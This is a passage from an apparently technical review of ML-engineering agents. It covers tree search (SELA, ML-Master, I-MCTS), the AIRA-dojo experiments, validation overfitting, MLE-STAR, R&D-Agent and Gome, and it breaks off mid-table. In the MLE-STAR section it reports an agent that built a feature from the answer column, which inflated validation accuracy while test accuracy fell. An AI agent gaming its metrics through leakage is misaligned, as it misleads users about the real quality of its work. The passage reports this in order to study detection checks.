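Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) comes from programs that play games such as Go. It differs from a greedy policy in that it regularly returns to branches it has neglected. Each round has four steps:

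1. Selection: starting at the root, the search moves to the child with the highest UCT value (defined below), and repeats this until it reaches a node where it can add a child.
2. Expansion: it adds the child, which here is a new or revised script.
3. Evaluation: it runs the script and turns the result into a reward. In a game, this step would play the game to its end.
4. Backpropagation: it adds the reward to the totals of the new node and every node above it, and adds one to each of their visit counts.

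UCT stands for "upper confidence bound for trees". Kocsis and Szepesvári published the rule in 2006. For a node with total reward Q and N visits,

UCT = Q / N + C · √(ln N_parent / N),

where N_parent is the number of visits to the node's parent and C is the exploration constant. The first term is the node's average reward. The second is a bonus that is large when the node has had few visits compared with its siblings.

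Suppose child A has an average reward of 0.6 over 10 visits and child B has 0.5 over 3, so the parent has had 13 visits. With C = 1.4, the values are

A: 0.6 + 1.4 · √(ln 13 / 10) ≈ 1.31

B: 0.5 + 1.4 · √(ln 13 / 3) ≈ 1.79.

A greedy policy would choose A, but UCT chooses B, because three visits are weak evidence that B is worse. If B keeps earning 0.5, it will get five more visits before UCT returns to A. Those visits take almost no time in a game, but for an MLE agent each one can mean training a model, and five visits at two hours each would use ten of the 24 hours.

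UCT is also sensitive to the scale of the reward. A game program typically gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but a good script and a mediocre one may differ by only 0.04 in AUROC. If two branches have had ten visits each and average 0.84 and 0.80, then with C = 1.4 the better branch gets only two more visits before UCT selects the other. A harness that uses raw scores as rewards may therefore divide its time almost evenly between good and mediocre branches.

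### Turning a score into a reward

Three systems from 2024 and 2025 handled this in different ways. *SELA* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the raw validation score as the reward, with C = 1.4. Before the search starts, a language model writes a pool of suggestions for each stage of a pipeline, from exploring the data to training and evaluating a model. Each node in the tree is one of these suggestions rather than a script, and a path down the tree is a plan for a pipeline. Another agent, Data Interpreter, turns the plan into code and runs it.

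Under ordinary UCT, a node with no visits has an infinite value, so the search tries every sibling before it goes deeper. SELA ran only ten experiments per run, and the choice of model, which often matters most, lies deep in the tree. Chi and colleagues therefore count an unvisited node as having 0.8 visits. If the parent has had three visits, an unvisited child has a value of 1.4 · √(ln 3 / 0.8) ≈ 1.64. A sibling with one visit and a score of 0.80 has a higher value, about 2.27, so the search continues below that sibling.

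*ML-Master* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of scripts with the same three operators as AIDE, but bases the reward on a few simple events instead of the score itself. A faulty script gets −1. Any other script gets one point for beating the best validation score so far, one for fixing a fault in its parent, and one for completing a round of improvement. The reward therefore works the same way whether the metric is AUROC or an error in dollars.

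It also discards the size of each gain. In the six-node run above, the rewards would be 1, 1, −1, 1, 1 and 0, assuming no round of improvement is complete. The next table shows their sum for each draft and its descendants, again with C = 1.4.

| Branch | Nodes | Best score | Average reward | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 2.87 |
| Boosted trees | 2, 5, 6 | 0.840 | 0.67 | 1.75 |
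| Neural network | 3, 4 | 0.810 | 0.00 | 1.33 |

UCT would next work on the logistic regression, which has the lowest score of the three. It has had only one visit, and it earned the point for a new best score because there was no earlier score to beat. False scores are a bigger problem. If a bug gives one script a perfect validation score, no later script can earn that point, and the search loses its main signal of quality.

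ML-Master also stops working on a node after more than three attempted improvements fail to beat the best earlier script on that path by at least 0.001, or after too many repairs in a row. Three workers search different branches at the same time.

Liang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *I-MCTS*, added the language model's own opinion to the reward. Training is slow, whereas a model can judge a plan in seconds. The value of a node is

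Q = α · (model's estimate) + (1 − α) · (measured score), with α = γ / (n + γ),

where n is the number of visits and γ = 0.2. Before the first visit, α is 1 and the estimate is all there is. After one visit α drops to 0.17, and after ten to 0.02. If the model expects 0.75 and the script scores 0.60, the node's value after one visit is about 0.63.

The estimate comes from prompting the model to score the solution out of 100 on seven criteria. Ten points are for documentation and reproducibility and another ten are for innovation and practicality, which may have little to do with the test score. The published algorithm also uses the blended value to make the final choice, so a well-documented pipeline could be chosen over a slightly more accurate one.

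### An early complaint about scalar feedback

Liang and colleagues criticized SELA for drawing all its suggestions from a pool that the model wrote before it had any results, and for using only a number from each experiment to guide its search. In their view, a number alone makes it hard to find good paths through a complex task, whereas an engineer would reassess the plan along the way.

Liang and colleagues addressed this by having the model write each new suggestion during the search. The model reads the current plan, code, metrics and validation score, criticises the solution, and then proposes one specific change for the next stage, avoiding ideas it has already tried at that point. On a used-car dataset, I-MCTS suggested computing each car's age at purchase from its purchase date and year of manufacture. They described SELA's suggestions for the same data as very similar to one another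 and lacking specifics.

ML-Master selects what the model reads in a similar way. Before writing a new script, the model gets the main insights and results from the parent node, including scores and error messages, and from nodes at the same depth in parallel branches. The parent gives it a starting point, and the parallel nodes show which ideas other workers are already trying. Liu and colleagues leave out the rest of the tree because they found that very long contexts make reasoning models less reliable.

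Both systems are tree searches that also rely on diagnosis. They still use the score to choose where in the tree to work, but they give the model much more information for choosing what to change.

### How much the search itself added

SELA has the cleanest test of a search policy among these systems. On six datasets, Chi and colleagues compared MCTS with random choices from the same pool of suggestions, and with Data Interpreter working alone. The normalised score was F1 (which combines precision and recall) for classification and 1 / (1 + log(1 + error)) for regression. Data Interpreter reached 56.4%, random choices 58.6% and MCTS 60.9%, so about half the gain came from having the pool of suggestions. The comparison has three runs per dataset and no margins of error, so the 2.3 points between MCTS and random choices are weak evidence that the search policy helps.

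Across all 20 of Chi and colleagues' datasets, SELA averaged 53.3%, compared with 47.1% for AIDE and 53.2% for AutoGluon, a conventional tool that uses no language model. They attribute AIDE's result to its greedy policy, but they allowed it only ten steps. If AIDE wrote five drafts, as it did for Wang and colleagues, only five steps remained for repairs and improvements, which is hardly enough to get stuck in a local optimum.

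Liang and colleagues removed parts of I-MCTS one at a time on the same six datasets.

| Version of I-MCTS | 5 experiments | 10 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.7% | 66.8% |
| Without the model's estimate in the reward | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| Without suggestions based on earlier results | not tested | 61.1% |

Reading earlier results before proposing a change added 5.7 points. The model's estimate added 2.8 points after five experiments but only 0.6 after ten, as would be expected if measured scores gradually make the estimate redundant. So better feedback helped more than a better reward, at least in this one small experiment.

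The I-MCTS paper's comparison with other systems is less reliable. It gives average scores on the 20 datasets of 58.6% for I-MCTS, 55.4% for SELA and 47.1% for AIDE. It reports that all the agents used the language model Qwen2.5-72B, but the averages for AIDE and Data Interpreter are identical to those that Chi and colleagues obtained with DeepSeek-V2.5. The regression results also appear to be on two different scales. If the house-price scores all use natural logarithms, they imply a typical error of about $25,000 for AutoGluon but only $100 to $200 for SELA and I-MCTS, which isn't credible. This pattern would appear if the scores used natural logarithms for the older systems and base-10 logarithms for the two newer ones. That mismatch would inflate the lead of SELA and I-MCTS over the rest, but it wouldn't affect the comparison between them.

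ML-Master had the strongest result on MLE-bench. With DeepSeek-R1 and 12 hours per task, it won medals in 29.3% of competitions, compared with 14.7% for AIDE with the same model. Its largest relative gain over AIDE was on the Medium tasks, where it won medals in 20.2% of competitions, compared with AIDE's 7.9%. AIDE's figure comes from a single run, but the overall difference is about 11 competitions out of 75, and the standard error of ML-Master's average over three runs was only 0.8 points.

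The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. ML-Master changed the search policy, the reward, the model's memory and the number of workers at once, and Liu and colleagues published no experiment that separates their effects. The three parallel workers alone could have made a large difference, since they allow more attempts in the same time. Toledo and colleagues later isolated the effect of the search policy by varying it while keeping the operators fixed.

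### The best case for search

The strongest argument for keeping a tree is that an agent can recover from a bad start. If half of all drafts crash, the chance that five independent drafts all crash is about 3%. An agent that commits to its first idea has to make it work, even if it was wrong for the data. In the six-node run, an agent that had started with the neural network would have spent its first steps on repairs and might never have tried boosted trees.

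A tree also protects against the model's poor judgement. The model can propose both a network and boosted trees for a particular table, and the agent can compare their results instead of relying on the model to predict which will work better. A wrong diagnosis wastes only one node, because the parent script remains unchanged. In a long conversation, the same mistake stays in the context and can influence everything that follows. These advantages mattered a great deal in 2024, when models often misdiagnosed their own errors and could not keep track of a day's work.

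Tree search makes the agent depend more heavily on its validation score. It chooses programs by score instead of by the model's judgment, which is an improvement only if the score ranks programs better than the model would. Search also needs enough experiments for that ranking to be useful. Chan and colleagues let a single script run for up to nine hours. If each script takes two hours, AIDE can run 12 in a day, and five of those may be first drafts.

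## Mid-2025: operators mattered more than the search policy, and selection lost medals

In July 2025 Toledo and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published an experiment that changed one part of an agent at a time. They built a framework, AIRA-dojo, that lets researchers replace an agent's search policy without changing its operators, or the reverse.

### Three policies, one kind of score

In AIRA-dojo's terms, AIDE combines a greedy search policy with operators for drafting, debugging and improving. Toledo and colleagues also count memory as an operator. Memory is a hand-written rule that selects which earlier attempts the model reads about before it writes.

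They compared three policies. The greedy policy is AIDE's. MCTS follows the four steps in the previous section, but writes five children each time it expands a node. The evolutionary policy keeps a fixed number of scripts and picks parents with probability proportional to their scores. It then improves one parent or merges two with an extra operator called crossover, and the new scripts replace the weakest ones.

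Every agent used the average score from five-fold cross-validation and submitted the script with the best average. Each script computed and printed its own score, which GPT-4o then read from the output, so the experiment controlled how the agents used the scores but not how the scripts measured them.

The main runs covered the 22 Lite tasks, with 24 hours and one H200 GPU per run. Toledo and colleagues used 20 seeds per task with DeepSeek-R1 and 10 with OpenAI's o3. They cut the time limit for a single script from nine hours to four, because in preliminary runs the shorter limit had produced more working scripts with no loss in performance.

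### With AIDE's operators, the policy hardly mattered

Toledo and colleagues first ran MCTS with AIDE's operators and exploration constants of 0, 0.25 and 0.75, but the medal rates barely differed. The evolutionary policy brought no gain either, and removing AIDE's memory made almost no difference. They concluded that the operators were limiting the agent's performance.

The settings may also have made MCTS behave much like a greedy policy. Toledo and colleagues rescaled all scores by the lowest and highest seen so far in the run, which solves the problem of raw scores being too close together. If the scores in a run range from 0.60 to 0.85, two branches that average 0.84 and 0.80 have rescaled averages of 0.96 and 0.80. With C = 0.25 and ten visits to each branch so far, the better branch gets about 350 more visits before UCT selects the other.

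Few runs last that long. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol Estapé and colleagues (2025) collected records from similar harnesses, which contain about 110 scripts per run, so MCTS would never return to the weaker branch in this example. With C = 0.75 it would return after 15 visits, so at least one of the three settings did explore, and it performed no better.

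### What the new operators changed

Toledo and colleagues then rewrote the operators, with three main changes.

AIDE's model reads a summary of all earlier designs, while the new operators give it a narrower memory. The draft and improve operators show it only the other children of the script it is working on, so that it proposes something different. The debug operator shows it every earlier attempt to fix the same fault, which should stop it from undoing a repair and then making it again.

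They added a complexity cue to the prompt to stop the model from starting with something too elaborate to get working. The prompt asks for a minimal solution while a node has fewer than two children, a moderate one when it has two to four, and an advanced one, such as an ensemble of specialised models, once it has five.

They also explicitly told reasoning models to think through the problem before answering, and removed these thoughts before passing the answer on. With the new operators, the model wrote about twice as many tokens on average. The main comparison made all three changes together, so it can't separate the benefit of better-chosen context from that of longer reasoning.

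### How much each change added

The headline result is a rise in medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%, between AIDE and the best of the new combinations. The individual comparisons say more about where the gains came from. (The results section gives AIDE's rate with R1 as 39.8%.)

| Change | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview, moved into AIRA-dojo | 35.2% | 45.9% | 10.7 |
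| Greedy policy with R1, new operators replace AIDE's | 39.8% | 45.5% | 5.7 |
| New operators with R1, MCTS replaces greedy | 45.5% | 47% | 1.5 |
| Later rerun with o3, more reasoning and better infrastructure | 47.7% | 55.0% | 7.3 |

The operators added almost four times as much as the search policy. But the largest gain came from moving the old agent, with the same model, into a new environment. That move also replaced an A10 GPU with a much larger H200, so the software may explain only part of the gain. In the later rerun, the infrastructure improvements included a faster file system and stored copies of popular pretrained models, which prevented download errors.

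The 1.5-point difference could plausibly be luck. In the o3 rerun, with 20 seeds per task, the standard error of the Lite average was 1.5 points. If the R1 averages are about as precise, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The 5.7-point difference for the operators is more than twice that.

The ranking of the search policies also varied between models and during a run. With R1, the greedy policy won the most gold medals (27% of runs). With o3, greedy and MCTS had similar overall medal rates, but MCTS was 2.2 points ahead on gold. Clear differences between the policies appeared only after about 19 hours.

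Results on a single task vary so much between runs that three seeds are rarely enough. In the o3 rerun, the agent won a medal in all 20 runs on two of the 22 Lite tasks and in none on five. On the other 15, it won a medal in some runs but not others. Toledo and colleagues showed that the ranking of their agents could easily change with fewer seeds, and they recommend at least ten per task and preferably 20. Running ten seeds on Lite takes about as many runs as three seeds on all 75 tasks.

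### Later tests of the search policy

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later called the finding about search policies "confounded by evaluation noise", because noisy scores could hide the advantage of a good policy.

Two experiments from 2026 nevertheless suggest that a more elaborate search policy adds little. Brilliantov and colleagues found no significant difference between search policies when coding agents wrote the candidates. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the same language model, the same code editor and 100 experiments on each of 18 research tasks. On a scale where 0 means no improvement over the starting code and 1 means an improvement equal to the metric's whole range, a greedy agent improved the test result by 0.192 on average and the best tree search by 0.193. The MCTS agent from AIRA-dojo tied for the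 lowest average, 0.132, and won the fewest head-to-head comparisons. To make the comparison fair, Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own editor and auxiliary systems, which may have hurt some agents more than others.

Despite the near-tie, results differed between tasks. The greedy agent did best where small changes to the code often helped, but came sixth of seven agents where they seldom did. Zou and colleagues divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, so this is only a first indication that the right policy depends on the task. Their own agent, which started greedily and explored several branches once progress stopped, had the highest average of the seven, 0.208.

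### Choosing by test score

The second half of the AIRA-dojo study examined how many medals the agents lost by relying only on validation scores. Toledo and colleagues compared normal R1 runs with R1 runs that used the test score both to guide the search and to pick the final submission.

| Agent | Medal rate gained when the test score does both jobs |
|---|---|
| AIDE's operators, greedy | 16.6 points |
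| New operators, greedy | 15 points |
| New operators, evolutionary | 12.4 points |
| New operators, MCTS | 9.4 points |

They then let the validation score guide the search as usual and used the test score only for the final choice. This oracle selection raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points according to the paper's summary, or 9 to 11.6 points according to its results section. Both ranges are above the gain from the new operators.

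Oracle selection recovered the whole loss for MCTS and the evolutionary policy. Their searches had already found programs good enough for those medals, but the agents submitted others. For the two greedy agents, oracle selection recovered just over 60% of the loss, so misleading scores probably also misdirected their searches. A greedy policy repeatedly returns to the top-scoring script, so one inflated score can make it waste many steps.

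These results partly support the objection about noise. Adding the gains to the medal rates with R1 gives about 60% for the greedy agent with new operators and about 56% for the MCTS agent, so accurate scores might well have changed the ranking, but in favour of the simpler policy. An agent that searches by test score can also overfit the test set, and a greedy agent may overfit it most.

Toledo and colleagues tried submitting several programs as a remedy. They took the k programs with the best validation scores and counted the best test score among them. As k grew, the medal rate approached that of oracle selection over the whole tree, which shows that good programs were often near the top of the validation ranking. Submitting several programs doesn't help an agent that may submit only one, because picking the best of the k requires the test labels.

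### Validation rose while test results fell

Toledo and colleagues also plotted two medal rates for each agent over the run. One treated the agent's validation scores as its test scores, and the other used its actual test scores. For AIDE, the first rate kept rising over the 24 hours, while the second levelled off and then fell slightly. The gap was smaller with the new operators.

They repeated the experiment with 10 seeds and ran the agents for 90 hours. AIDE's medal rate stopped improving. The greedy and MCTS agents with the new operators improved together until about hour 50, when MCTS began to decline. The greedy agent reached about 53% before it declined too. Validation results kept improving, and both agents ended with a gap similar to AIDE's.

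Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting. As in Chan and colleagues' 100-hour runs, the earlier medal-winning programs were still in the tree, but the agent had switched to others.

### How much of the oracle's gain is luck

Oracle selection overstates what better validation could achieve, because it also favours solutions that scored well on the test set by chance. The effect could be large on MLE-bench, where the new test sets usually contain a tenth of the labelled data. If an agent cross-validates on the other nine tenths, the test set has a ninth as many rows as the validation data, so test scores have three times the standard error of validation scores.

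Suppose the phone company keeps 1,000 of its 10,000 labelled customers for testing, and an agent writes 100 programs. Their true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and their mistakes are independent. The standard error is 0.42 points on the 9,000 validation rows and 1.26 points on the test rows. The formulas for choosing the best of N candidates give these leads over the average program, in percentage points.

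| The agent chooses by | Expected lead in test score | Expected true lead |
|---|---|---|
| Validation score | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| True accuracy | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Test score | 4.0 | 1.6 |

Oracle selection, which picks the program with the best test score, seems to gain 1.7 points over selection by validation score, but a perfect validation score would gain only 0.2. The program that oracle selection picks is also worse for future customers than the one that validation picks.

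In real runs, bugs and changing splits make validation scores much less reliable than the standard error suggests, so better validation could recover more than in this example. But similar programs make similar mistakes, which reduces the role of luck. The AIRA-dojo results don't show which effect is larger, so the 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what a better final choice could recover from the same set of programs.

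Even small errors of either kind can decide a medal. Audran-Reiss and colleagues found that in about half of the Lite tasks, the best human score and the bronze threshold differ by less than 3%.

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports that scores from internal validation splits predicted test performance with only 72.2% accuracy. The paper attributes this to overfitting and to differences between the validation and test data, but noise in the test scores would also lower the figure.

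The decline over 90 hours is just as hard to interpret. Adaptive overfitting would cause it if the agents gradually fitted their programs to chance patterns in the validation data, as Cawley and Talbot's optimiser did. Evaluation noise would also cause it, because each script in AIRA-dojo computed its own validation score and a longer run had more chances to produce a false one. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to score every script in the same way, on the same rows, and see whether the decline remains. Hambardzumyan and colleagues did this in March 2026 and attributed the decline to noise.

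### Does it help to start with different ideas?

The narrower memory and the complexity cue were both ways to get more varied scripts from the language model. In November 2025, Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested whether variety itself improves results. They analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, which used six language models and 264,000 GPU hours. For each of the first drafts in a run, usually five, they recorded the type of model the agent planned to train, such as boosted trees or a convolutional network (a neural network common in image recognition).

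Their measure of diversity is the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of drafts that use type i. If all five drafts use boosted trees, H is 0. With three boosted trees, one convolutional network and one transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models), it is 1.37. With five different types it is 2.32.

The operators clearly affected the variety of models in the drafts. With o3, 70% of AIDE's first drafts used boosted trees or convolutional networks. With the new operators and the same greedy policy, the four most common model types together made up 68%.

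Agents with higher entropy also won more medals, but this correlation is weak evidence that variety was the cause. The agents formed two clusters: those running on o3 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models had varied drafts and many medals, while those running on Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM had less varied drafts and fewer medals. A more capable model may simply use a wider range of methods and also write better code.

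Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on Lite, with R1 and ten seeds per task. They removed the complexity cue and the request for varied ideas, and told R1 to propose ideas similar to its earlier ones. The share of tasks on which the agent tried at most two model types rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell by 6.9 points with the greedy policy and by 8.4 with MCTS.

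About half of the drop came from two tasks that require converting written text into its spoken form in English and Russian. The agents with similar ideas repeatedly tried to use T5, a pretrained language model, and ran out of time. The other agents sometimes made the same mistake, but they had other ideas to try. Across all tasks, the share of runs with a valid submission fell from 98% to 92% with the greedy policy and to 90% with MCTS.

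Variety thus helped partly by making the agent less likely to try only ideas it could not implement, and this benefit should shrink as models write better code. The rest of the drop, about four points, is not much larger than chance variation with ten seeds. The intervention also changed more than variety, because removing the complexity cue removed the instruction to start with something simple. When Audran-Reiss and colleagues instead varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, the medal rate did not change.

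Results from other benchmarks conflict. An earlier version of *FML-bench* (2025), with eight tasks, found that agents with more diverse exploration improved more. In the 2026 version, with 18 tasks, Zou and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.012) between an agent's result and the number of distinct solution families it tried relative to the length of its run. They measured diversity over whole runs that started from working code, whereas Audran-Reiss and colleagues looked at first drafts written from scratch. Diversity may matter most before an agent has a working program.

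## 2023 to March 2026: from written self-critique to Gome, an agent that reasons about the next edit

Toledo and colleagues found that agents gained more medals from better operators than from a better search policy. An operator decides what to change in a program, and most of the agents described so far made that decision in a single prompt. Since 2023, other researchers had been studying how a language model can turn the result of one attempt into advice for the next. Researchers began using this idea in MLE agents in 2025. In March 2026, a group led by Microsoft Research Asia published Gome, an agent built around the idea, and tested it against tree search.

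### Turning a result into written advice

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave an agent repeated attempts at the same task. After each failure, a language model reads the attempt and its score and writes a short note on what went wrong. The agent's next prompt includes the last one to three notes. Shinn and colleagues call these notes a "semantic" gradient signal because they give the agent a direction in which to improve.

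In AlfWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts. Without the notes, it stopped improving after six or seven attempts. On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, showing the agent its latest attempt helped, and adding a written reflection raised accuracy by another 8 points. But in this test the agent also learned after each attempt whether its answer was correct, which would be equivalent to an MLE agent seeing its test score.

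*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) has one model write a draft, criticise it and revise it for up to four rounds, without an outside evaluator. Results improved by about 20 points on average over seven tasks, but hardly at all in mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models rarely detected their own mistakes, and ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

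ChatGPT sped up 24.8% of programs when it revised them without feedback, 26.0% with general advice to make the code more efficient, and 27.5% with advice about a particular fault.

An MLE agent usually has better feedback than a model checking its own mathematics, because it can run its program and get a validation score. But if that score is wrong, the agent has to notice the error itself, which the models in *Self-Refine* did badly.

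*Automatic “Differentiation” via Text* (2024) took the comparison with gradients further. Its system, TextGrad, handles programs with several steps, such as one model call whose output feeds another. In a neural network, backpropagation works backwards from the final error to calculate how much each earlier part contributed. TextGrad instead passes written criticism backwards, so that a comment on the final answer becomes a comment on each earlier step. According to Stanford HAI's *TextGrad*, a short introduction, the system can turn a general "reason step by step" prompt into one tailored to a particular application.

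### MLE-STAR: finding the part to change

In June 2025, Nam, Yoon and colleagues introduced *MLE-STAR*, which used experiments to decide which part of a pipeline to work on. They criticised earlier agents for rewriting whole programs at once and moving on before exploring any one part properly.

MLE-STAR first searches the web for four models suited to the task, tests them and merges those that work well together. It then runs two nested loops. In the outer loop, the agent writes an ablation study, a script that disables or alters parts of the pipeline one at a time and measures the effect. The results for the customer example might look like this.

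| Version of the pipeline | Validation AUROC |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.840 |
| Without complaints per month | 0.832 |
| Without rescaling of monthly spend | 0.839 |
| With default settings for the trees | 0.821 |

The tree settings have the largest effect, so the inner loop changes only that block of code. It tries four plans in turn, and the model writes each new plan using the scores of the earlier ones. MLE-STAR keeps the best result if it beats the current program, then starts a new ablation study.

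An ablation measures how much a block contributes now, which may differ from how much it could still improve. If the tree settings are already close to ideal, removing them lowers the score most, but refining them gains little. The ablation also relies on small differences between validation scores, and each one requires an extra training run.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 22 Lite tasks, MLE-STAR won medals in 43.9% of runs, compared with 25.8% for AIDE with the same model. This 18-point difference is about twice its standard error. Combining several finished solutions accounts for 6 of the points, and the web search, targeted refinement and extra checks together account for the other 12. The web search may have contributed a lot, because AIDE mostly chose ResNet, a 2015 design, for image classification, while MLE-STAR mostly chose newer networks. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, MLE-STAR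 won medals in 63.6% of runs.

One of the checks is for leakage. Before a script runs, a model reads the data-preparation code and rewrites it if test-set information has entered the training data. Nam and colleagues report that without this check, the agent built an input from the answer column in a task about predicting which passengers of a fictional spaceship disappeared. Validation accuracy rose from 0.8188 to 0.8677, but test accuracy fell from 0.8033 to 0.7343.

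### R&D-Agent: separating the idea from the code

*R&D-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two agents. A Researcher reviews how well earlier solutions performed and proposes an idea. A Developer writes the code, reads the error logs and debugs the program on a small sample of the data before running it on the full dataset. The Developer therefore handles a crash caused by a missing library without involving the Researcher, and finds bugs in minutes instead of hours.

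In the first version, from May 2025, R&D-Agent with o1-preview won medals in 22.4% of runs on all 75 MLE-bench tasks, compared with 16.9% for AIDE with the same model. Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Developer also allows each role to use a different model. With o3 as Researcher and GPT-4.1 as Developer, the rate was again about 22.4%. It rose to 24.0% when the agent ran two lines of work one after the other and merged them at the end.

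By October 2025, Yang and colleagues had expanded the design and reached 35.1% with GPT-5 in 12 hours on one V100, an older Nvidia GPU. They also tested versions of the system with one part removed, mostly running each version once.

| Version of R&D-Agent with GPT-5 | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| Complete, average of three runs | 35.1% |
| Simpler memory | 32.0% |
| No common evaluation of the best candidates | 30.7% |
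| No planning of effort over time | 26.7% |
| One-step reasoning | 26.7% |
| A single chain of attempts | 25.3% |
| Debugging on the full dataset | 24.0% |

Debugging on a sample, a plain engineering measure, made the biggest difference. The figure for a single chain is hard to interpret, because that version may have done worse only because it averaged 19 attempts per task instead of 46.

This study also measured the selection gap. In one complete run, the agent's own choices won medals on 34.7% of tasks, and oracle selection would have won them on 37.3%, a difference of two competitions. Toledo and colleagues had found larger losses, of 9 to 13 points, on the Lite tasks. R&D-Agent fixes the data split at the start of a run and rescores the best candidates from its different branches on the same validation set, which may explain much of its smaller gap. However, the two studies used different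 models, tasks and running times, and a gap of two competitions in a single run is a rough estimate.

### How Gome works

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built Gome on the R&D-Agent code. In *Reasoning as Gradient*, they argue that tree-search agents waste most of what a run produces, because they reduce its logs and errors to a score and use that score to choose which program to keep. Gome keeps a current program and asks the model what to change in it and why.

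Gome runs four such chains of revisions, called traces, in parallel. The model writes the starting idea for each trace after reading the earlier ones, with instructions to propose something different. In the customer example, one trace might start with boosted trees and another with a neural network. Each trace then repeats the same cycle.

First, Gome runs the program and collects the new validation score, the trace's best score so far, the logs, and the differences between the new code and the trace's best program.

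Next comes an acceptance check with three stages:

1. Fixed rules check the format of the output.
2. The model reads the code for leakage and signs of overfitting, such as the use of test labels or of information from the future.
3. The model judges whether the change had its intended effect. If the new score is about as good as the best so far or better, it also judges the quality of the code.

A program must pass the first two stages before the model weighs all the feedback and decides whether to accept the program. Suppose the script adds a column with the share of customers on each contract type who left, calculated from all 10,000 rows, including the validation rows. This raises the neural network's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.93. A harness that ranks programs by score would keep this one, but Gome's model might notice the leak, reject the program and pass the reason on to the next step.

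When Gome accepts an edit, it stores the idea, the feedback and the change in score in a success memory that all four traces can read. It can accept an edit that slightly lowers the score if the code is better, but a trace replaces its best program only when the score is higher.

The model then lists the current problems and proposes a specific change, called a hypothesis, for each. Early on, it finds problems by comparing the program with the task. After four failures or three accepted changes, it also uses the run's history. After 12 failures or eight accepted changes, it uses only that history.

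The model scores each hypothesis on five criteria, and Gome combines the scores with fixed weights. The example below uses invented scores out of 10.

| Criterion | Weight | Lower the learning rate | Train one model per contract type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 0.4 | 7 | 8 |
| Alignment with the problem | 0.2 | 9 | 5 |
| Novelty | 0.2 | 3 | 8 |
| Feasibility | 0.1 | 10 | 6 |
| Risk and reward | 0.1 | 9 | 4 |
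| Weighted total | | 7.1 | 6.8 |

If the model had given the second idea 9 for impact, that idea would lead with a total of 7.2. So the ranking depends heavily on the model's guess about how much each change will help. The success memory also raises the scores of ideas that resemble past successes.

With a single trace, Gome picks at random from the ideas with the highest totals. The main experiments use four traces, and in that setting the model chooses instead. It is given its own hypotheses, the idea in the success memory with the largest score gain, and a sample of other ideas from that memory. It may pick one, modify one or write a new one.

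The sample favours ideas that resemble the current hypotheses and ideas that scored well. The weight of each idea is exp(U), with

U = α · S · e^(−γL) + β · tanh(Δ),

where S is the similarity between the two ideas, L is the number of iterations so far and Δ is the idea's lead over the trace's best score. The constants α, β and γ set the balance, and similarity counts for less as the run goes on. The formula has the same problem with scale as UCT. If β is 1, a lead of 0.04 in AUROC raises an idea's weight by only 4%. If the metric is an error in dollars, a lead of $5 and a lead of $5,000 both multiply the weight by about 2.7.

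At the end, Gome reruns the best programs with several random seeds and submits the one with the highest average validation score.

### What the gradient analogy supports

Gradient descent is the standard way to train neural networks. If L(θ) is the error of a network with parameters θ, the gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the error changes with each parameter. Each step moves against it:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ),

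where η is the step size. If the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved, then any step size up to 1/K guarantees

L(θ_new) ≤ L(θ) − (η/2) · ‖∇L(θ)‖².

Each step therefore lowers the error until the gradient reaches zero.

Gome has no such guarantee. A program has no derivative, and the distance between a network and a set of boosted trees has no natural measure. The model's proposal is a prediction in words, which can be wrong however small the edit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analogy is functional, not mathematical. They also note that Gome may get stuck when a task needs a completely different approach, but they consider this rare because most pipelines can be repaired and improved step by step.

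The gradient analogy usefully distinguishes a score, which measures how good a program is, from a gradient, which also gives a direction for improving it. Following that direction beats trying random changes as long as it is accurate, but the advantage disappears as it gets noisier. Zhang and colleagues therefore predicted that Gome would lose to tree search with weak models and win with strong ones. That prediction doesn't really depend on the analogy, though, since anyone would expect a better adviser to give more useful advice.

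The Gome paper also compares the success memory to momentum and the parallel traces to distributed training, but more loosely. Momentum averages recent gradients, good and bad, whereas the success memory keeps only accepted ideas. In standard distributed training, many machines calculate gradients for the same network and average them. In Gome, each trace develops a different program and reuses ideas from the others, which is closer to evolutionary search.

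Gome still uses the validation score to choose between programs. The score is one factor in whether Gome accepts a change and which ideas spread between traces, and it determines each trace's best program and the final submission. Gome differs from AIDE mainly in how it arrives at the next edit.

### Ten models, with and without tree search

To test their prediction, Zhang and colleagues built Gome-MCTS, which shares Gome's code but replaces the structured reasoning and success memory with Monte Carlo tree search. Gome-MCTS keeps the acceptance check, so the difference between the two agents can't come from catching false scores. They also reran ML-Master, the tree-search agent from 2025. Every run lasted 12 hours on one V100.

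| Model | Runs | Gome-MCTS | Gome | Gome's lead over Gome-MCTS, in points | ML-Master |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 5.3% | 3.3% | −2.0 | 6.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 2 | 12.0% | 10.7% | −1.3 | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 13.8% | 12.0% | −1.8 | 13.3% |
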